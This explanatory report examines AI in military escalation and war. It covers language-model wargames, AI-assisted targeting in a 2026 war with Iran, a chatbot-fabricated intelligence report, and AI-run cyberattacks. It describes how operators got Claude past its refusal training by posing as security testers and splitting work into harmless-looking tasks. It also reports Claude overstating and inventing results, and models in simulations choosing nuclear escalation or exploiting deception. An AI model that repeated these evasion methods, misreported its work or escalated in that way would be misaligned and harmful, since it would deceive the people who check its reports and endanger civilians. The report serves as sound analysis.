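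The models' forecasts matter too, because a military might use a model to predict an enemy's next move. They were fairly accurate in games without a deadline, where Claude's were off by an average of 85 points on the scale that runs to 1,000. But Gemini twice predicted restraint just before GPT-5.2 made the move that ended in all-out war. In one of those games, Gemini had noted that GPT-5.2's habit of "crying wolf" might hide a real attack.

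The accidents came closest to testing a flash war, because each began with a move that nobody had chosen. The models did not reliably try to repair the damage. In one game, Gemini wrote that its accident had made it look more reckless than it was, and that it would use that reputation to keep captured territory.

### The rules of the game

In *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, League and Dawson (2026) expected the same behaviour but didn't see it at first. They work at Lawrence Livermore, an American nuclear weapons laboratory. In their game, AI players led Red and Blue, two nuclear-armed states with an old border dispute. The first time, the two sides set off nuclear demonstrations but avoided war. The researchers then gave Red new tactical nuclear weapons, and the crisis ended without even a demonstration. Finally, they told Red to settle the dispute on its own terms, and the players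 used nuclear weapons.

League and Dawson suspect that the goals researchers set cause much of the escalation in such games. Their players chose their own aims in the first two versions and could write any move they liked, whereas Payne's players picked moves from a list in a contest that someone had to win. League and Dawson ran each version only a few times, so they cannot tell which difference mattered. Even a model that goes to war in 63 per cent of such games would have about a 1 in 20 chance of ending three in a row peacefully.

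Payne's prompts partly support their suspicion. In one scenario, the attacking side's prompt included the words "this opportunity may not come again", and Claude repeated them as a reason to act. The briefing also described one of the leaders as unpredictable, so some of the "madman" reasoning that Payne found in Gemini came from the briefing. Not all of it did, however, since Gemini treated unpredictability as a strategy in 29 per cent of its turns, Claude in 14 per cent and GPT-5.2 in none.

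Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, blame language models' failure to de-escalate on their training text. The classic books on nuclear strategy are mostly about threats and resolve, and far fewer authors have written about how to accept a defeat or end a nuclear war early. Governments also exaggerate in public how ready they are to use nuclear weapons, because deterrence depends on it. Officials mostly express their doubts in private, so a model trained on public documents learns the exaggeration but few of the doubts.

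Payne hypothesizes that human-feedback training made GPT-5.2 less likely to escalate until it faced certain defeat, which is consistent with what Stanford HAI reported in 2024 about a model without that training. Panda and Reddie also read him as suggesting that the training makes models escalate, which is closer to the opposite of his hypothesis.

League and Dawson propose an experiment to test these explanations against each other. It would run a few hundred games with one model and one scenario, varying only whether the players receive a goal and whether they choose from a list. If nuclear use depends on whether the players receive a goal, the earlier studies mostly measured the effects of their games' rules. If it stays high in all four combinations, the model or its training text is the more likely cause.

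Other simulations have ended less violently. RUSI's *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War* describes simulations that most often ended in stalemates, pauses or hard bargaining after severe damage. When the models used nuclear weapons, they usually made limited strikes for a specific military purpose rather than attacking cities. The author reached similar conclusions from tabletop exercises.

Stanford's war games returned to the news in September 2026, when *Experts warn of AI warfare risk* (Ruberry, 2026) cited them alongside a report that a chatbot's error had nearly led US forces to intercept a Chinese ship. Jacquelyn Schneider, who runs the wargaming programme at Stanford's Hoover Institution and worked on Rivera's study, discussed her research the next day in the podcast *War Games and the Limits of AI for Airmen* (Schneider and McSpadden, 2026). In Schneider's view, AI models tend to escalate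 once the stakes become open-ended. Payne uses "open-ended" to mean games without a deadline, whatever their stakes, so his finding that GPT-5.2 was most passive in those games does not necessarily contradict her view.

Newer models have surpassed all the ones Rivera, Lamparth and Payne tested, and League and Dawson do not name the models they tested. The published figures are therefore a poor guide to how the strongest models of late 2026 would play. Stronger models might be more cautious, or only better at winning whatever game the researcher has set up.

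### From a simulated war to a real one

No state is known to let a language model decide when to use force, and Payne writes that nobody proposes letting one make nuclear decisions. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026) gives practical reasons to expect this to last. An enemy could manipulate the data such a system relied on, and there is no record of past nuclear wars to train it on.

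Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, are less confident that every nuclear power will hold back. They point to the Soviet "dead hand" system as a precedent for automating launch decisions, and think automation might appeal to weaker states that are losing ground. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, an article in the Texas National Security Review, predicts that the more confident a state is that it could still retaliate after a nuclear attack, the less likely it is to adopt AI in ways that allow escalation at machine speed.

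A model is more likely to influence a war by advising someone than by deciding alone. Suppose a model wrongly recommends escalation in 30 crises out of 100, and leaders follow that bad advice one time in ten. The advice then causes three escalations. Games in which the model decides alone can help to estimate how often it would give bad advice, but not how often leaders would follow it. The West Point cadets followed wrong AI advice about 8 per cent of the time, but they were identifying pictures of aircraft, which is a poor guide to how a president would treat advice about war.

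Advice about conventional weapons can also be dangerous. Hirsh (2025), in *The AI Doomsday Machine Is Closer to Reality Than You Think*, reports that experts find it increasingly hard to separate nuclear decisions from conventional ones. A program that recommends bombing a radar site may not take into account that the radar is also used to warn of nuclear attack.

Nobody dies in a simulation, and Payne thinks the models may lack the fear that restrained Kennedy and Khrushchev in the Cuban missile crisis of 1962. Human players also know they are in a game. League and Dawson say that wargames push people towards action more than real life does, so even the experts in Lamparth's study may have been more aggressive than they would be in office. A model advising a real government might behave quite differently from one in a simulation, because it would work from intelligence reports and would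 probably have no score to maximise.

Running more games does not remove such errors, because every copy of a model has the same biases. A thousand runs would precisely measure how that model behaves under those prompts, but this could still be far from what happens in a real crisis. Models may also repeat history instead of responding to the game. In a set of Napoleonic wargames that League and Dawson ran, France invaded Russia in 1812 every time, whatever the situation on the map.

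When a language model also acts as umpire, as in Rivera's study, its descriptions of events can also distort the game. If the umpire describes an ambiguous naval patrol as a provocation, the players respond to it as one. *AI Is Not Ready for Strategic Conflicts* (Matlin, 2026) lists five ways such games can fail, including escalation through the umpire's rulings and a lack of strategic imagination. Matlin argues that no government should base plans or policy on a wargame run by language models without an auditable case that it is safe to do so, but recommends such games for stress-testing AI tools that influence decisions.

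The existing evidence can support using these experiments to stress-test models. If a model recommends nuclear strikes when its instructions tell it to win, a military that plans to use it as an adviser should know that before a crisis. Planning staff routinely give their tools objectives, so League and Dawson's third game may resemble military use more closely than their first two. The experiments cannot give a probability of war, and as Panda and Reddie emphasize, games between models reveal little about how human leaders behave.

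### Using AI to gain time

Fast analysis can give leaders more time to decide. Suppose a missile from a submarine would land in 12 minutes. If officers need seven minutes to check whether the warning is real, leaders have five left to decide. If software does the same checks in one minute, they have 11. Leaders keep the extra time only if nobody demands a faster decision because the analysis is faster.

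The software would also have to check the sensors directly, not only the messages it receives. In 1980 a faulty chip corrupted messages from the US warning centre, and officers recognised the error partly by checking the satellites and radars. A program that summarised only the corrupted messages would have repeated the false warning.

Rendall and colleagues describe several ways that more capable AI could make war less likely. It could supply better information, help monitor arms control agreements, and be less subject to the emotions and mental limits that cause leaders to misread each other. Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang (2026), in *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk*, also think that AI tools for crisis management could partly offset the escalation pressure that AI creates. But they think AI will shorten the time for decisions too. During the Cold War, the superpowers often had hours to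 stop a smaller war from drawing them in.

Slovic and Lin (2026), in *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war*, fear that current systems will do the reverse, by reinforcing leaders' blind spots, speeding up escalation and overloading them with information. The effect depends largely on what the tool does. A program that reduces 400 reports to the three that contradict the official view would help a hurried president, but one that turns every unusual radar reading into an alert would make the overload worse.

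Lin (2025) argues that AI could even strengthen human control over nuclear weapons in some settings, and considers a use lower-risk when little depends on the result, people have time to review it, and there is a clear standard for judging it. It also helps if businesses already use the technology and if operators can isolate it when it fails and limit the damage. Translating a rival government's speech for a linguist to check meets most of these conditions, while ranking retaliation options during an attack meets almost none.

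Models showed restraint in some of Payne's games. When GPT-5.2 played itself in the alliance crisis, neither side went beyond nuclear signalling in 40 turns, although one was slowly losing territory. In another game, Claude suggested that each side might be mistaking the other's defensive preparations for an attack, and de-escalated. In a different game, however, it identified a dangerous spiral and then chose a large nuclear campaign. Its stated reason was that backing down would look weak. A leader may therefore find a model's diagnosis of a crisis more useful than its recommendation.

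The claim that AI can have a calming influence still rests mainly on argument. A fair test would put many human teams through the same crisis, with both false alarms and real attacks, and give half of them an AI tool for checking facts. Researchers would compare how many false alarms and real attacks the two groups recognised and how long they took before using force. Language models could write the scenarios and sort the transcripts, two of the uses that Panda and Reddie recommend, but experienced players would still be the main cost.

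## The war with Iran: 13,000 targets, a school and a Chinese ship, 2026

On 28 February 2026 the United States and Israel began bombing Iran. The American part of the campaign, Operation Epic Fury, was the Pentagon's first large war with AI-assisted targeting. A language model worked inside the main targeting system, but people still decided whether to use force, a decision researchers had given to models in simulated crises. US forces attacked a great many targets quickly. A strike on a school and a false report about a Chinese ship are better evidence than the number of targets of whether people could still catch mistakes at that pace.

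### What Maven and Claude did

Klare (2026), in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, describes what the Maven Smart System did in the war, drawing largely on a March talk by Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief, at a Palantir conference. Maven combined radar signals, satellite and drone images and intercepted communications into one picture of the battlefield. It then identified the friendly unit best placed to strike a target and suggested how to do so, including the direction of attack and the munitions. Officers could choose a target and a plan by clicking on one screen. After a strike, the software went through the damage reports and produced a new target list within minutes.

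Accounts differ on how much of this work was done by Claude, Anthropic's language model, which became part of Maven in late 2024. Air Force Times reports that Claude ranked targets by strategic importance and drafted a legal justification for each strike. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* says it suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. Defense One's *What the Claude AI chatbot really does for CENTCOM* instead describes Claude as a sophisticated interface that helped operators work with Maven's other models. The parts of Maven that combine data and assess damage are older than any language model.

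These accounts partly describe the same thing in different words. If an officer asks for the most important missile batteries near a port and Claude returns a ranked list, Claude has in one sense suggested targets, even if other software found every battery. The ranking affects which targets the officer examines first, so if Claude did the ranking, calling it an "interface" understates its influence.

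People still did much of the planning. Defense One sets out the process as Shashank Joshi of The Economist describes it. A commander asks for options, and intelligence staff build a database of thousands of possible targets, along with a "no-strike" list of places such as schools. A weapons specialist matches munitions to targets, a lawyer advises the commander, planners turn the results into a war plan, and operations staff issue the orders. Maven shortened some of these steps, but Pentagon policy required a person to select every target, which makes Maven a decision-support system.

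Iran has challenged that description. Its UN envoy alleged in November that systems from Palantir and Anthropic selected about 2,000 targets in four days, according to NewsAgo's *Iran denounces U.S. use of AI in war* (2026), a summary of a CBS report. NewsAgo treats the figure as unverified, but it matches the one in Stanley's sworn declaration. The disagreement is over whether the software selected those targets or helped people select them.

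The war also showed how much the military depended on one supplier. The Wall Street Journal's *U.S. Strikes in Middle East Use Anthropic, Hours After Trump Ban* (2026) reports that President Trump launched the attack with the help of Anthropic's tools within hours of announcing that the government would stop using them. Klare attributes the ban to Anthropic's refusal to work on autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance. The Pentagon has since recruited OpenAI and other companies to replace Anthropic.

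### "Days into seconds" and "weeks to hours"

In May Stanley told Congress that Maven and a companion data platform had enabled US forces to strike more than 13,000 targets within weeks. Klare reports that the White House gave the same total for the first 38 days, including more than 2,000 command-and-control targets, 1,500 air-defence targets and 1,450 industrial targets. That averages about 340 targets a day, or roughly one every four minutes.

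Stanley said in one passage that the software had compressed "targeting timelines from days into seconds", and in another that it had cut the time needed to "synchronize targeting" across the Middle East from weeks to hours. He did not define either measure. The seconds probably refer to a single staff task, such as matching a weapon to a target, because even a missile fired from nearby takes longer than that to arrive. Synchronising probably means getting several headquarters to agree who will strike what, and when.

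The two claims imply very different gains. Cutting a task from two days to 20 seconds would make it 8,640 times faster, while cutting one from two weeks to four hours would make it 84 times faster. Such gaps are normal when software speeds up one step and people still have to do others. The smaller gain is probably closer to what a commander experiences, but neither figure covers the whole kill chain.

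Stanley said AI could sift data "often more accurately" than an analyst working alone, but he gave no accuracy figures. He also did not say how many proposed targets reviewers rejected, how many strikes hit the wrong object or how many civilians died. Air Force Times cites Pentagon data from 2024 in which Maven identified objects correctly about 60 per cent of the time, compared with 84 per cent for human analysts. Those figures are too old to describe the 2026 system, and they cover only object recognition.

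Stanley's other numbers measure adoption. Maven had more than 50,000 users, and the Pentagon's AI systems had four times as many users as before and consumed eight times as much data each day. He concluded that "the question now is not whether it works" but how to extend it to more than three million people. His testimony supports the claim that AI speeds up parts of an attack, but adds no evidence about whether it is reliable.

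### Whether the tempo served the war's aims

The first day was exceptionally intense. Kane and Chaudhry (2026), in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System*, put it at roughly 1,000 targets, at more than twice the tempo of the opening of the 2003 invasion of Iraq. If US forces had struck 2,000 by the end of the fourth day, as Stanley declared, they averaged about 330 a day over the next three days and about 320 a day for the rest of the 38. (The early counts vary, and The Decoder cites a figure of more than 3,000 for the first days.)

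Software probably didn't limit the later rate. Kane and Chaudhry cite a book on Project Maven for the claim that the program has since reached 5,000 targets in a single day, about 15 times the campaign's average. A shortage of aircraft, munitions or worthwhile targets is a more likely limit. If so, the military could have given up some of Maven's speed to check targets and still struck as many.

US officials argue, plausibly, that striking again quickly kept Iran from rebuilding. Suppose a country has 400 missile launchers and can repair or replace 10 a day. An attacker who destroys eight a day will never eliminate them, but one who destroys 20 a day will do so in 40 days. Speed can therefore change the outcome, as well as how soon it comes, if the attacker destroys launchers faster than the country can repair or replace them. Testing this argument would require an estimate of what Iran had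 left, but the White House published a count of what the United States had hit.

The opening strikes killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, but Iran kept fighting and hit back at targets that included commercial data centres in the Gulf. The Strait of Hormuz became a major battlefield. In July, more than four months after the war began, US commanders were still launching strikes. Early in the war, Joshi saw "operational excellence" without a "causal mechanism" connecting the targets to the war's aims, as quoted by Defense One. Little that happened in the following months answered his criticism. The campaign's speed did not bring a quick victory, though a slower campaign might have gone worse for the United States.

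### The school in Minab

The deadliest reported strike of the war hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, a city in southern Iran, on the war's first morning. The school stood in the same walled compound as a base of the Revolutionary Guard, Iran's paramilitary force. The building had once belonged to the base, but the Iranians had fenced it off and turned it into a school more than a decade earlier.

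The Associated Press's *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a U.S. strike* (2026) reports that teachers learned that bombs had begun to fall on Tehran at about 9:40 and phoned parents to come and collect their children. One father took his 10-year-old son home by way of the supermarket and heard the explosions ten minutes later. The provincial governor put the strike at about 10:45, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). Munitions hit at least five buildings in the compound. Later reports say two Tomahawk cruise missiles struck the school and its grounds, though the Associated Press could not verify the number.

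The US military had mistakenly believed for years that the site was a Guard naval facility. According to The Decoder's summary of a Los Angeles Times investigation, an intelligence analyst noticed in 2019 that the site had changed and recorded this in a digital tool. The tool was not linked to the official database the military uses to develop targets, so the note never reached commanders. Other staff reviewed the building several times, but nobody corrected the entry.

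That official database dates from the 1980s and still depends heavily on people typing in changes. Its automated replacement is years late, and in 2020 congressional auditors pointed out long-standing deficiencies. At least two other intelligence databases have never been connected to the official one. Maven gave commanders a single screen, but some of the government's information could not reach it.

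The New York Times reported that the imagery was seven years old, which would date it to about 2019. Its age alone is a weak explanation, because walls already separated the school from the base by 2017, and a commercial satellite image from 2018 showed painted walls, a football pitch and playground markings. A careful look at a clear picture from 2019 should have raised doubts. Either the military's pictures lacked that detail, or nobody studied them again once the building had been labelled in the database. The school also had its own website.

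US doctrine includes an optional further check, target vetting, in which staff verify the intelligence behind a target. CENTCOM reviewed its targets before the war, but it is unclear whether anyone ordered vetting. A former senior intelligence official told the Los Angeles Times that skipping vetting for the first day of a new campaign would be unthinkable. Jack Shanahan, the retired general who once led Project Maven, said a command had no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence. He also described targeting as a neglected career and said he could barely find people to fill posts in 2017.

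The no-strike list also failed. Wes Bryant, who worked in the Pentagon office that was updating such lists, told the Associated Press that staff knew the list was out of date. The updates stopped when Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth cut the office. CENTCOM's team for assessing civilian harm had shrunk from ten people to one.

### Counting the dead

Published death tolls run from 157 to 182. The blast left many bodies unrecognisable, and by that evening doctors could only estimate that they had at least 108 bodies. Iranian state media reported around 150 dead the next day and later 168. Airwars spent months matching names and identified 157 of the dead, 123 of them children aged 13 or younger and 34 adults. It puts the total between 157 and 168.

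American reports varied too. In March, Michigan Public (2026) gave at least 165 deaths and The Philadelphia Inquirer at least 175. In May, Bloomberg Government's *Iranian Girls School Investigation Near End, Centcom Chief Says* (2026) gave about 180. The highest count, 168 children and 14 adults, is in Cohen's *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*, which attributes it to Iranian state media. The figure of 168 is probably the total number of deaths rather than the number of children, since Airwars has named more than twice as many adults. The Airwars range is the best available because it is based on the names of victims.

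### An investigation without published findings

The United States opened a formal investigation in March, after a preliminary assessment found it at fault. An officer from outside CENTCOM submitted a first version of the report in April. On 19 May CENTCOM's commander, Admiral Brad Cooper, told Congress that the investigation was "coming to an end". Lawmakers were still asking for the findings on 13 July, according to *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike* (Stewart and Ali, 2026). In September the Pentagon still said the incident was under investigation, while officials told Bloomberg that the full report had been nearly complete for months. By contrast, the Pentagon took less than a month to accept responsibility and explain its actions after a US drone strike killed ten civilians in Kabul in 2021.

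Nearly everything known about the causes of the Minab strike therefore comes from anonymous officials, some of whom may want to protect their own agencies. Trump said in June that he did not think the United States had carried out the strike. In July he accepted that old intelligence or an American mistake was possible, but doubted that any report could be conclusive.

The delay matters for safety as well as accountability. Cohen's sources said CENTCOM had restricted the interviews to a handful of officers, although the information could have helped commanders still choosing targets avoid similar mistakes. CENTCOM had also not ordered the usual final stage of damage assessment, in which Defense Intelligence Agency analysts examine all the relevant imagery. A US official replied that the independent investigation was meant to replace that stage, and that it took time because the failures went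 back years. But the same database supplied other targets. If one entry in 1,000 had a similar error, a campaign of 13,000 targets would include about 13 such errors.

### AI error, bad data or haste

People had labeled the site as military long before the war, and there is little evidence that software itself misidentified the school. Officials told The New York Times in March that new technology was unlikely to have caused the error, and former officers interviewed in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) also blamed humans. Klare, citing CENTCOM's preliminary assessment, writes that the school ended up on an AI-generated target list without adequate human supervision, which would mean that AI passed on an old human error.

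Bloomberg's investigation in September gave AI a larger role in the school strike. According to its sources, investigators named excessive reliance on Maven as one contributing cause, alongside faulty intelligence, old imagery and staff cuts. Some CENTCOM personnel had expected Maven to flag stale or inconsistent intelligence, and it did not. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026), from a partisan newsletter, and the French article *Les enquêteurs du Pentagone affirment que l'IA de Palantir est à l'origine* relay Bloomberg's findings, but both headlines overstate AI's role.

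This is the automation bias seen in earlier targeting systems, but here the staff relied on the absence of warnings from Maven as well as on its output. They assumed it had run a check that it may never have run. Palantir told Bloomberg that it is not responsible for the underlying data or for spotting deficiencies in it, and that nothing showed its software to be at fault. After the strike, the company added a function to Maven that re-examines the intelligence behind a target and flags inconsistencies that people missed. The update suggests that the missing check was feasible, though it does not prove that the old version was defective.

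Bad data explains how the school became a target, and such errors can happen without AI or much time pressure. In 1999, American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three people because US maps and databases still had the embassy at its old address. A slower campaign in 2026, planned entirely by people using the same database, could also have hit the school.

Haste best explains why nobody caught the error. An order for an extensive assault came in the last days of February, according to Bloomberg, and staff used Maven to finish in minutes work that had taken hours. Cohen's sources say databases carried warnings that the intelligence on possible Iranian targets was severely out of date, but senior commanders bypassed them for "expediency" in the rush to supply targets. If so, one more automatic warning from Maven might not have saved the school, because commanders were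 already bypassing warnings.

The three explanations are compatible when we consider what would have prevented the strike. Correcting the database entry would have prevented it regardless of the pace of targeting. Extra time would have helped only if someone had used it to check a recent image or search for the school online. Removing Maven would have left the false entry in place, but a staff able to prepare fewer targets might have dropped this one or examined it more closely. The strike is stronger evidence of a problem with how commanders used AI than with the accuracy of its models.

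### Twenty-one teams around the clock

A thousand targets in a day is one every 86 seconds. That rate can be used to estimate how many people it would take to check the targets properly, though no single person had to work that fast.

If one team spent half an hour on each target, looking at a recent satellite picture, searching public maps and websites, and comparing the results with the database, a thousand targets would take 500 hours. Finishing them in 24 hours would require about 21 teams on duty at all times, or 63 teams working eight-hour shifts. With three people in each team, the military would need 189 reviewers, less than 0.4 per cent of Maven's 50,000 users. At the campaign's average of 340 targets a day, about seven teams on duty would be enough.

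The staff responsible for preventing civilian harm could not have come close to keeping up with the strikes. One person working 12 hours a day and spending half an hour on each target can check 24 a day, so CENTCOM's single remaining specialist would have needed six weeks for the first day's list. The former team of ten could have finished in just over four days. They would have had to start before the war, but a naval base can't be moved the way a missile launcher can. The argument for speed is therefore weakest for fixed targets like the naval base the military thought it was hitting in Minab.

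A half-hour review would not have caught the error if it had relied on the official database, which listed the site as a naval facility. A lawyer reading a legal justification that software had drafted from the same entry would have been misled too. The check has to include evidence that does not come from the database.

Software could do much of this checking. Some targeting experts told the Los Angeles Times that it could automatically compare targets with services such as Google Maps and send anomalies to a person. If it flagged 50 of the 1,000 targets, reviewing each for half an hour would take 25 hours instead of 500, so one team working around the clock could finish in about a day. AI would then give people more time to scrutinize targets instead of less. An enemy could mark its barracks as schools on a public map, however, so a person would still have to judge the flagged cases.

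### The Chinese ship

In another incident that spring, during the war with Iran, an intelligence report circulated across the US military claiming that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components for a nuclear weapons programme. Software had apparently produced the false claim, whereas in Minab people had given software a false label. Lillis and Cohen (2026) revealed the incident for CNN on 18 September in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*.

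TechSpot's *An AI hallucination nearly started a war between the US and China* reports that an analyst asked a chatbot to assess information Special Operations Command Pacific had obtained about the ship's cargo manifest. The chatbot wrongly identified material for a nuclear weapons programme, and the analyst then used AI to write an intelligence report based on that answer.

The military began to plan an interception, four sources familiar with the episode told CNN, which Slashdot's *Fake AI Intelligence Almost Made the US Military Start a War* (2026) quotes. Two of them said that armed personnel were preparing to board and military aircraft were already in the air when officials looked at the report more closely. The officials found that AI had written at least part of it, and the operation did not go ahead.

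All the sources are anonymous. It is not public which chatbot the analyst used, whether it was a commercial or a government system, or what the ship was really carrying. TechSpot relays comments from US officials, including one who said that government chatbots are usually built from commercial products, but no official Pentagon reply about the incident. Officials also told CNN that the military has had other problems with AI hallucinations, which are fluent statements that a model has made up.

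The claim that the report "almost started a war" comes from one source, though Ruberry and most other coverage repeated it. In 1993 US officials wrongly insisted that a Chinese freighter, the Yinhe, was carrying ingredients for chemical weapons to Iran. The dispute lasted weeks and ended when an agreed inspection in a Saudi port found none. An armed boarding during the war with Iran would have been riskier than that inspection, but it was still more likely to cause a diplomatic crisis than a war with China.

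The episode was not a flash war either, since no automated systems reacted to one another and people had enough time to stop. AI made it easier for a guess to turn into an official document. An answer that looks tentative in a chat window looks as if an analyst has checked it once it is formatted as an intelligence report and forwarded from one headquarters to the next. Each reader could assume that somebody earlier had compared it with the manifest.

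Human review stopped the operation, which supports the containment claim, but it did so very late. Officials seem to have succeeded because they asked where the report came from. A label identifying it as AI-written would have prompted that question before any aircraft took off. The Jerusalem Post's *US nearly launches military operation over AI-generated information* reports that officials fear such mishaps could lead to "catastrophic miscalculations" as the military adopts more AI.

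### How often language models make things up

Measured rates of fabrication depend heavily on the task. Kane and Chaudhry cite HalluLens, a 2025 test in which leading models gave false answers to between 27 and 85 per cent of short factual questions. When asked about things that do not exist, models invented an answer up to 94 per cent of the time. Newer models have replaced those tested, so the figures are a poor guide to exact rates in late 2026.

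The analyst's question probably required knowledge that no manifest contains, such as whether a certain pump or valve belongs in a nuclear programme. Many such parts have ordinary industrial uses. Needing that outside knowledge would make the task riskier than just reading the text in front of the model. A model that doesn't know the answer may make up a plausible one, and a question that mentions weapons makes a frightening answer more plausible.

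Even a low rate of false reports would cause trouble at military scale. Suppose analysts put 200 manifests a day through a chatbot, and it falsely reports nuclear parts in 1 per cent of them, which is two false reports a day, or 730 a year. If one ship a year carries such parts and the chatbot always detects it, only one alert in 731 is true. The same arithmetic applied to Cold War missile warnings, but a chatbot's answer comes with no record of past false alarms.

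People are also bad at noticing these errors. Defense One (2026) describes research from the Wharton business school that found that people who use language models spend less and less time checking the results. They relied on a model's judgement even when they knew it was wrong, a habit the researchers call "cognitive surrender". A Princeton paper found that chatbots' flattery gives users false confidence. Analysts in the war with Iran reportedly faced growing pressure to use AI to publish faster, which would make checking rarer. Yet one analyst might need half an hour a day to compare two alarming reports with the original manifests.

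## Cyber operations and attacks on military AI, 2025 to 2026

Officials had time to catch the false report about the Chinese ship because ships and aircraft take time to move. Cyberattacks don't have this delay because the attacker only has to send data. Military AI also gives an enemy more targets, including its software and the buildings it runs in, which a drone can hit.

### Why cyberspace is fastest

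Kapko (2026) reports in *Microsoft pins ConnectWise supply-chain attack to China-state aligned threat group* that AI agents run by a group called Storm-0940 made 2,900 sign-in attempts a minute while trying to enter more than 2,250 cloud tenants, the separate areas where a cloud company keeps each customer's data. At that rate, they could try every tenant once in about 47 seconds, or make almost 35,000 attempts in the 12 minutes that a B-1 bomber needed to reach Saddam Hussein's suspected location in 2003.

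Microsoft pointed out that agents also work through nights and holidays and try several ways in at once, as reported in *China State-Aligned Group Storm-0940 Used Agentic AI* (Burke, 2026). Unlike a missile that misses, a failed sign-in uses up almost no resources. Most of Storm-0940's attempts failed, according to *Microsoft blames ConnectWise attacks on Chinese state hacker using ARTEX AI agents* (Greig, 2026). But in several cases the group gained privileged access to an organisation's systems less than three hours after first targeting it.

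### An espionage campaign run mostly by Claude

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) is the first detailed account of such an operation. In September 2025 the company discovered that a group it considers Chinese and state-sponsored was using Claude to attack about 30 organisations, including technology companies and government agencies. The group broke into a few of them.

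Anthropic trains Claude to refuse such work. The operators evaded this training by posing as employees of security firms testing their clients' defences, and by dividing the attack into small tasks that each looked harmless. Copies of Claude then mapped the targets' networks, looked for flaws, wrote code to exploit them, tried stolen passwords and sorted the stolen data by intelligence value. People chose the targets and approved the main steps, such as moving from searching a network to breaking into it.

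Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work. In one example, Claude spent one to four hours finding and exploiting a flaw, and a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing its findings. If every job took Claude four hours and a reviewer ten minutes, one reviewer could keep about two dozen jobs going at once. However, Anthropic can see only what people do with Claude, so its estimate leaves out any planning or programming they did elsewhere, which would lower the AI's share of the whole operation.

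Claude often overstated its results and sometimes invented them, for example by reporting passwords that did not work or presenting public information as a secret discovery. The operators had to check everything, which Anthropic called an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. Software can test a password within a second and discard it if it fails, but nobody can test a list of suspected militants that way, so the same kind of errors would be a bigger obstacle in choosing bombing targets.

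### State-linked campaigns in 2026

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes how quickly this way of working spread. One group, whose methods and targets match those of Russian state espionage, had agents test its malware against security products and rewrite it until it went undetected. Defenders normally slow attackers by learning to recognise their tools, but this group had automated its response. Drones that steer themselves can resist jamming, but their software is a new target for spies. The group also stole the complete software development kit for a drone's vision system and spent several days working out how the system was built.

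A Chinese-speaking group, which included two undergraduates, ran AI agents around the clock to search for unknown flaws in network equipment. One of its workflows identified more than a dozen possible flaws in a month.

Other groups used ARTEX, a free tool for testing a network's security, within weeks of its release in July 2026. They included Storm-0940 and the China-based group Vapor Panda, according to The Hacker News' *FBI Warns Hackers Are Using Autonomous AI to Attack Government* (2026).

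| | Organisations targeted | Reported results |
|---|---|---|
| **Chinese state-sponsored group, September 2025** | About 30 | A handful of break-ins |
| **Russian-linked group, 2026** | More than 20 | Stolen email from at least eight organisations |
| **Chinese-speaking group, 2026** | About 50 | Data from a school-technology company and a government agency, and access to a retailer |
| **Storm-0940, autumn 2026** | More than 2,250 cloud tenants | Privileged access at "many", though most attempts failed |
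| **Vapor Panda, October 2026** | More than 200 | Malware planted at nine |

Vapor Panda planted malware at fewer than one in 20 of its targets. In Switzerland, four of the first five attacks known to have used AI agents succeeded, two of them against critical infrastructure, according to The Hacker News in *Switzerland Confirms AI-Assisted Cyberattacks Breached Critical Infrastructure Operators* (2026). The rates probably differ because a security company that finds an attacker's records can count the failures, while a government mostly hears about attacks serious enough for someone to report.

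People still chose the targets and supervised the agents in most of these campaigns. CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, said in December 2026 that the tools change the speed of attacks but not the techniques. But in November, Google described what its analysts believe is the first cyberattack that AI carried out from start to finish. *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack* (Otto, 2026) reports that the targets appeared to be French media, entertainment and education websites, and that Google did not link the attack to any state. Someone still had to set the system up, but nobody took part in the intrusion. *Google flags urgency as AI reshapes cyber threats* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that, as of April, Google had not widely seen mass attacks by fully independent agents.

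Such tools are also hard to withdraw. The code-hosting site GitHub removed ARTEX on 8 October after reports of abuse. By late November, researchers had found 8,427 ARTEX control panels exposed on the internet, and 90 per cent of them had first appeared after the removal. Some of the panels belonged to legitimate testers.

These campaigns support the claim that AI speeds up attacks. They are much weaker evidence that it helps win wars, because their known results are stolen data and access to networks. No public evidence shows that an AI-run cyberattack has disabled a weapon or decided a battle.

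### Whether attack or defence gains more

AI that finds software flaws can help an attacker exploit them or a defender fix them. The figures for 2026 look better for attackers. Google counted 22 "zero-days" (flaws the software's maker did not yet know about) that attackers exploited in August, up from an average of 11 a month earlier in the year and eight a month in 2025. August may be a fluke, and Google's count does not separate flaws found by AI from those found by people.

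A software fix can show attackers the flaw it removes. The system in Google's November case compared widely used programs before and after each update, identified the flaw the update had removed, and wrote code to exploit it on machines that had not yet installed the update. Suppose an organisation takes 14 days to install a fix and attackers need ten days to write a working exploit. The attackers then have four days to use it. If AI cuts the writing time to one day, they have 13 days, and the organisation would have to install the fix within five days to limit them to four again.

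Slow installation of software updates already seems to matter a great deal. Google Cloud's *Cloud Threat Horizons Report* found that third-party software flaws accounted for 2.9 per cent of the break-ins it studied in the first half of 2025 and 44.5 per cent in the second. Attackers mainly used flaws that were already public, so many victims could probably have protected themselves with an update. Militaries may find it especially hard to update quickly, because they need to test a weapon's new software with the weapon before relying on it.

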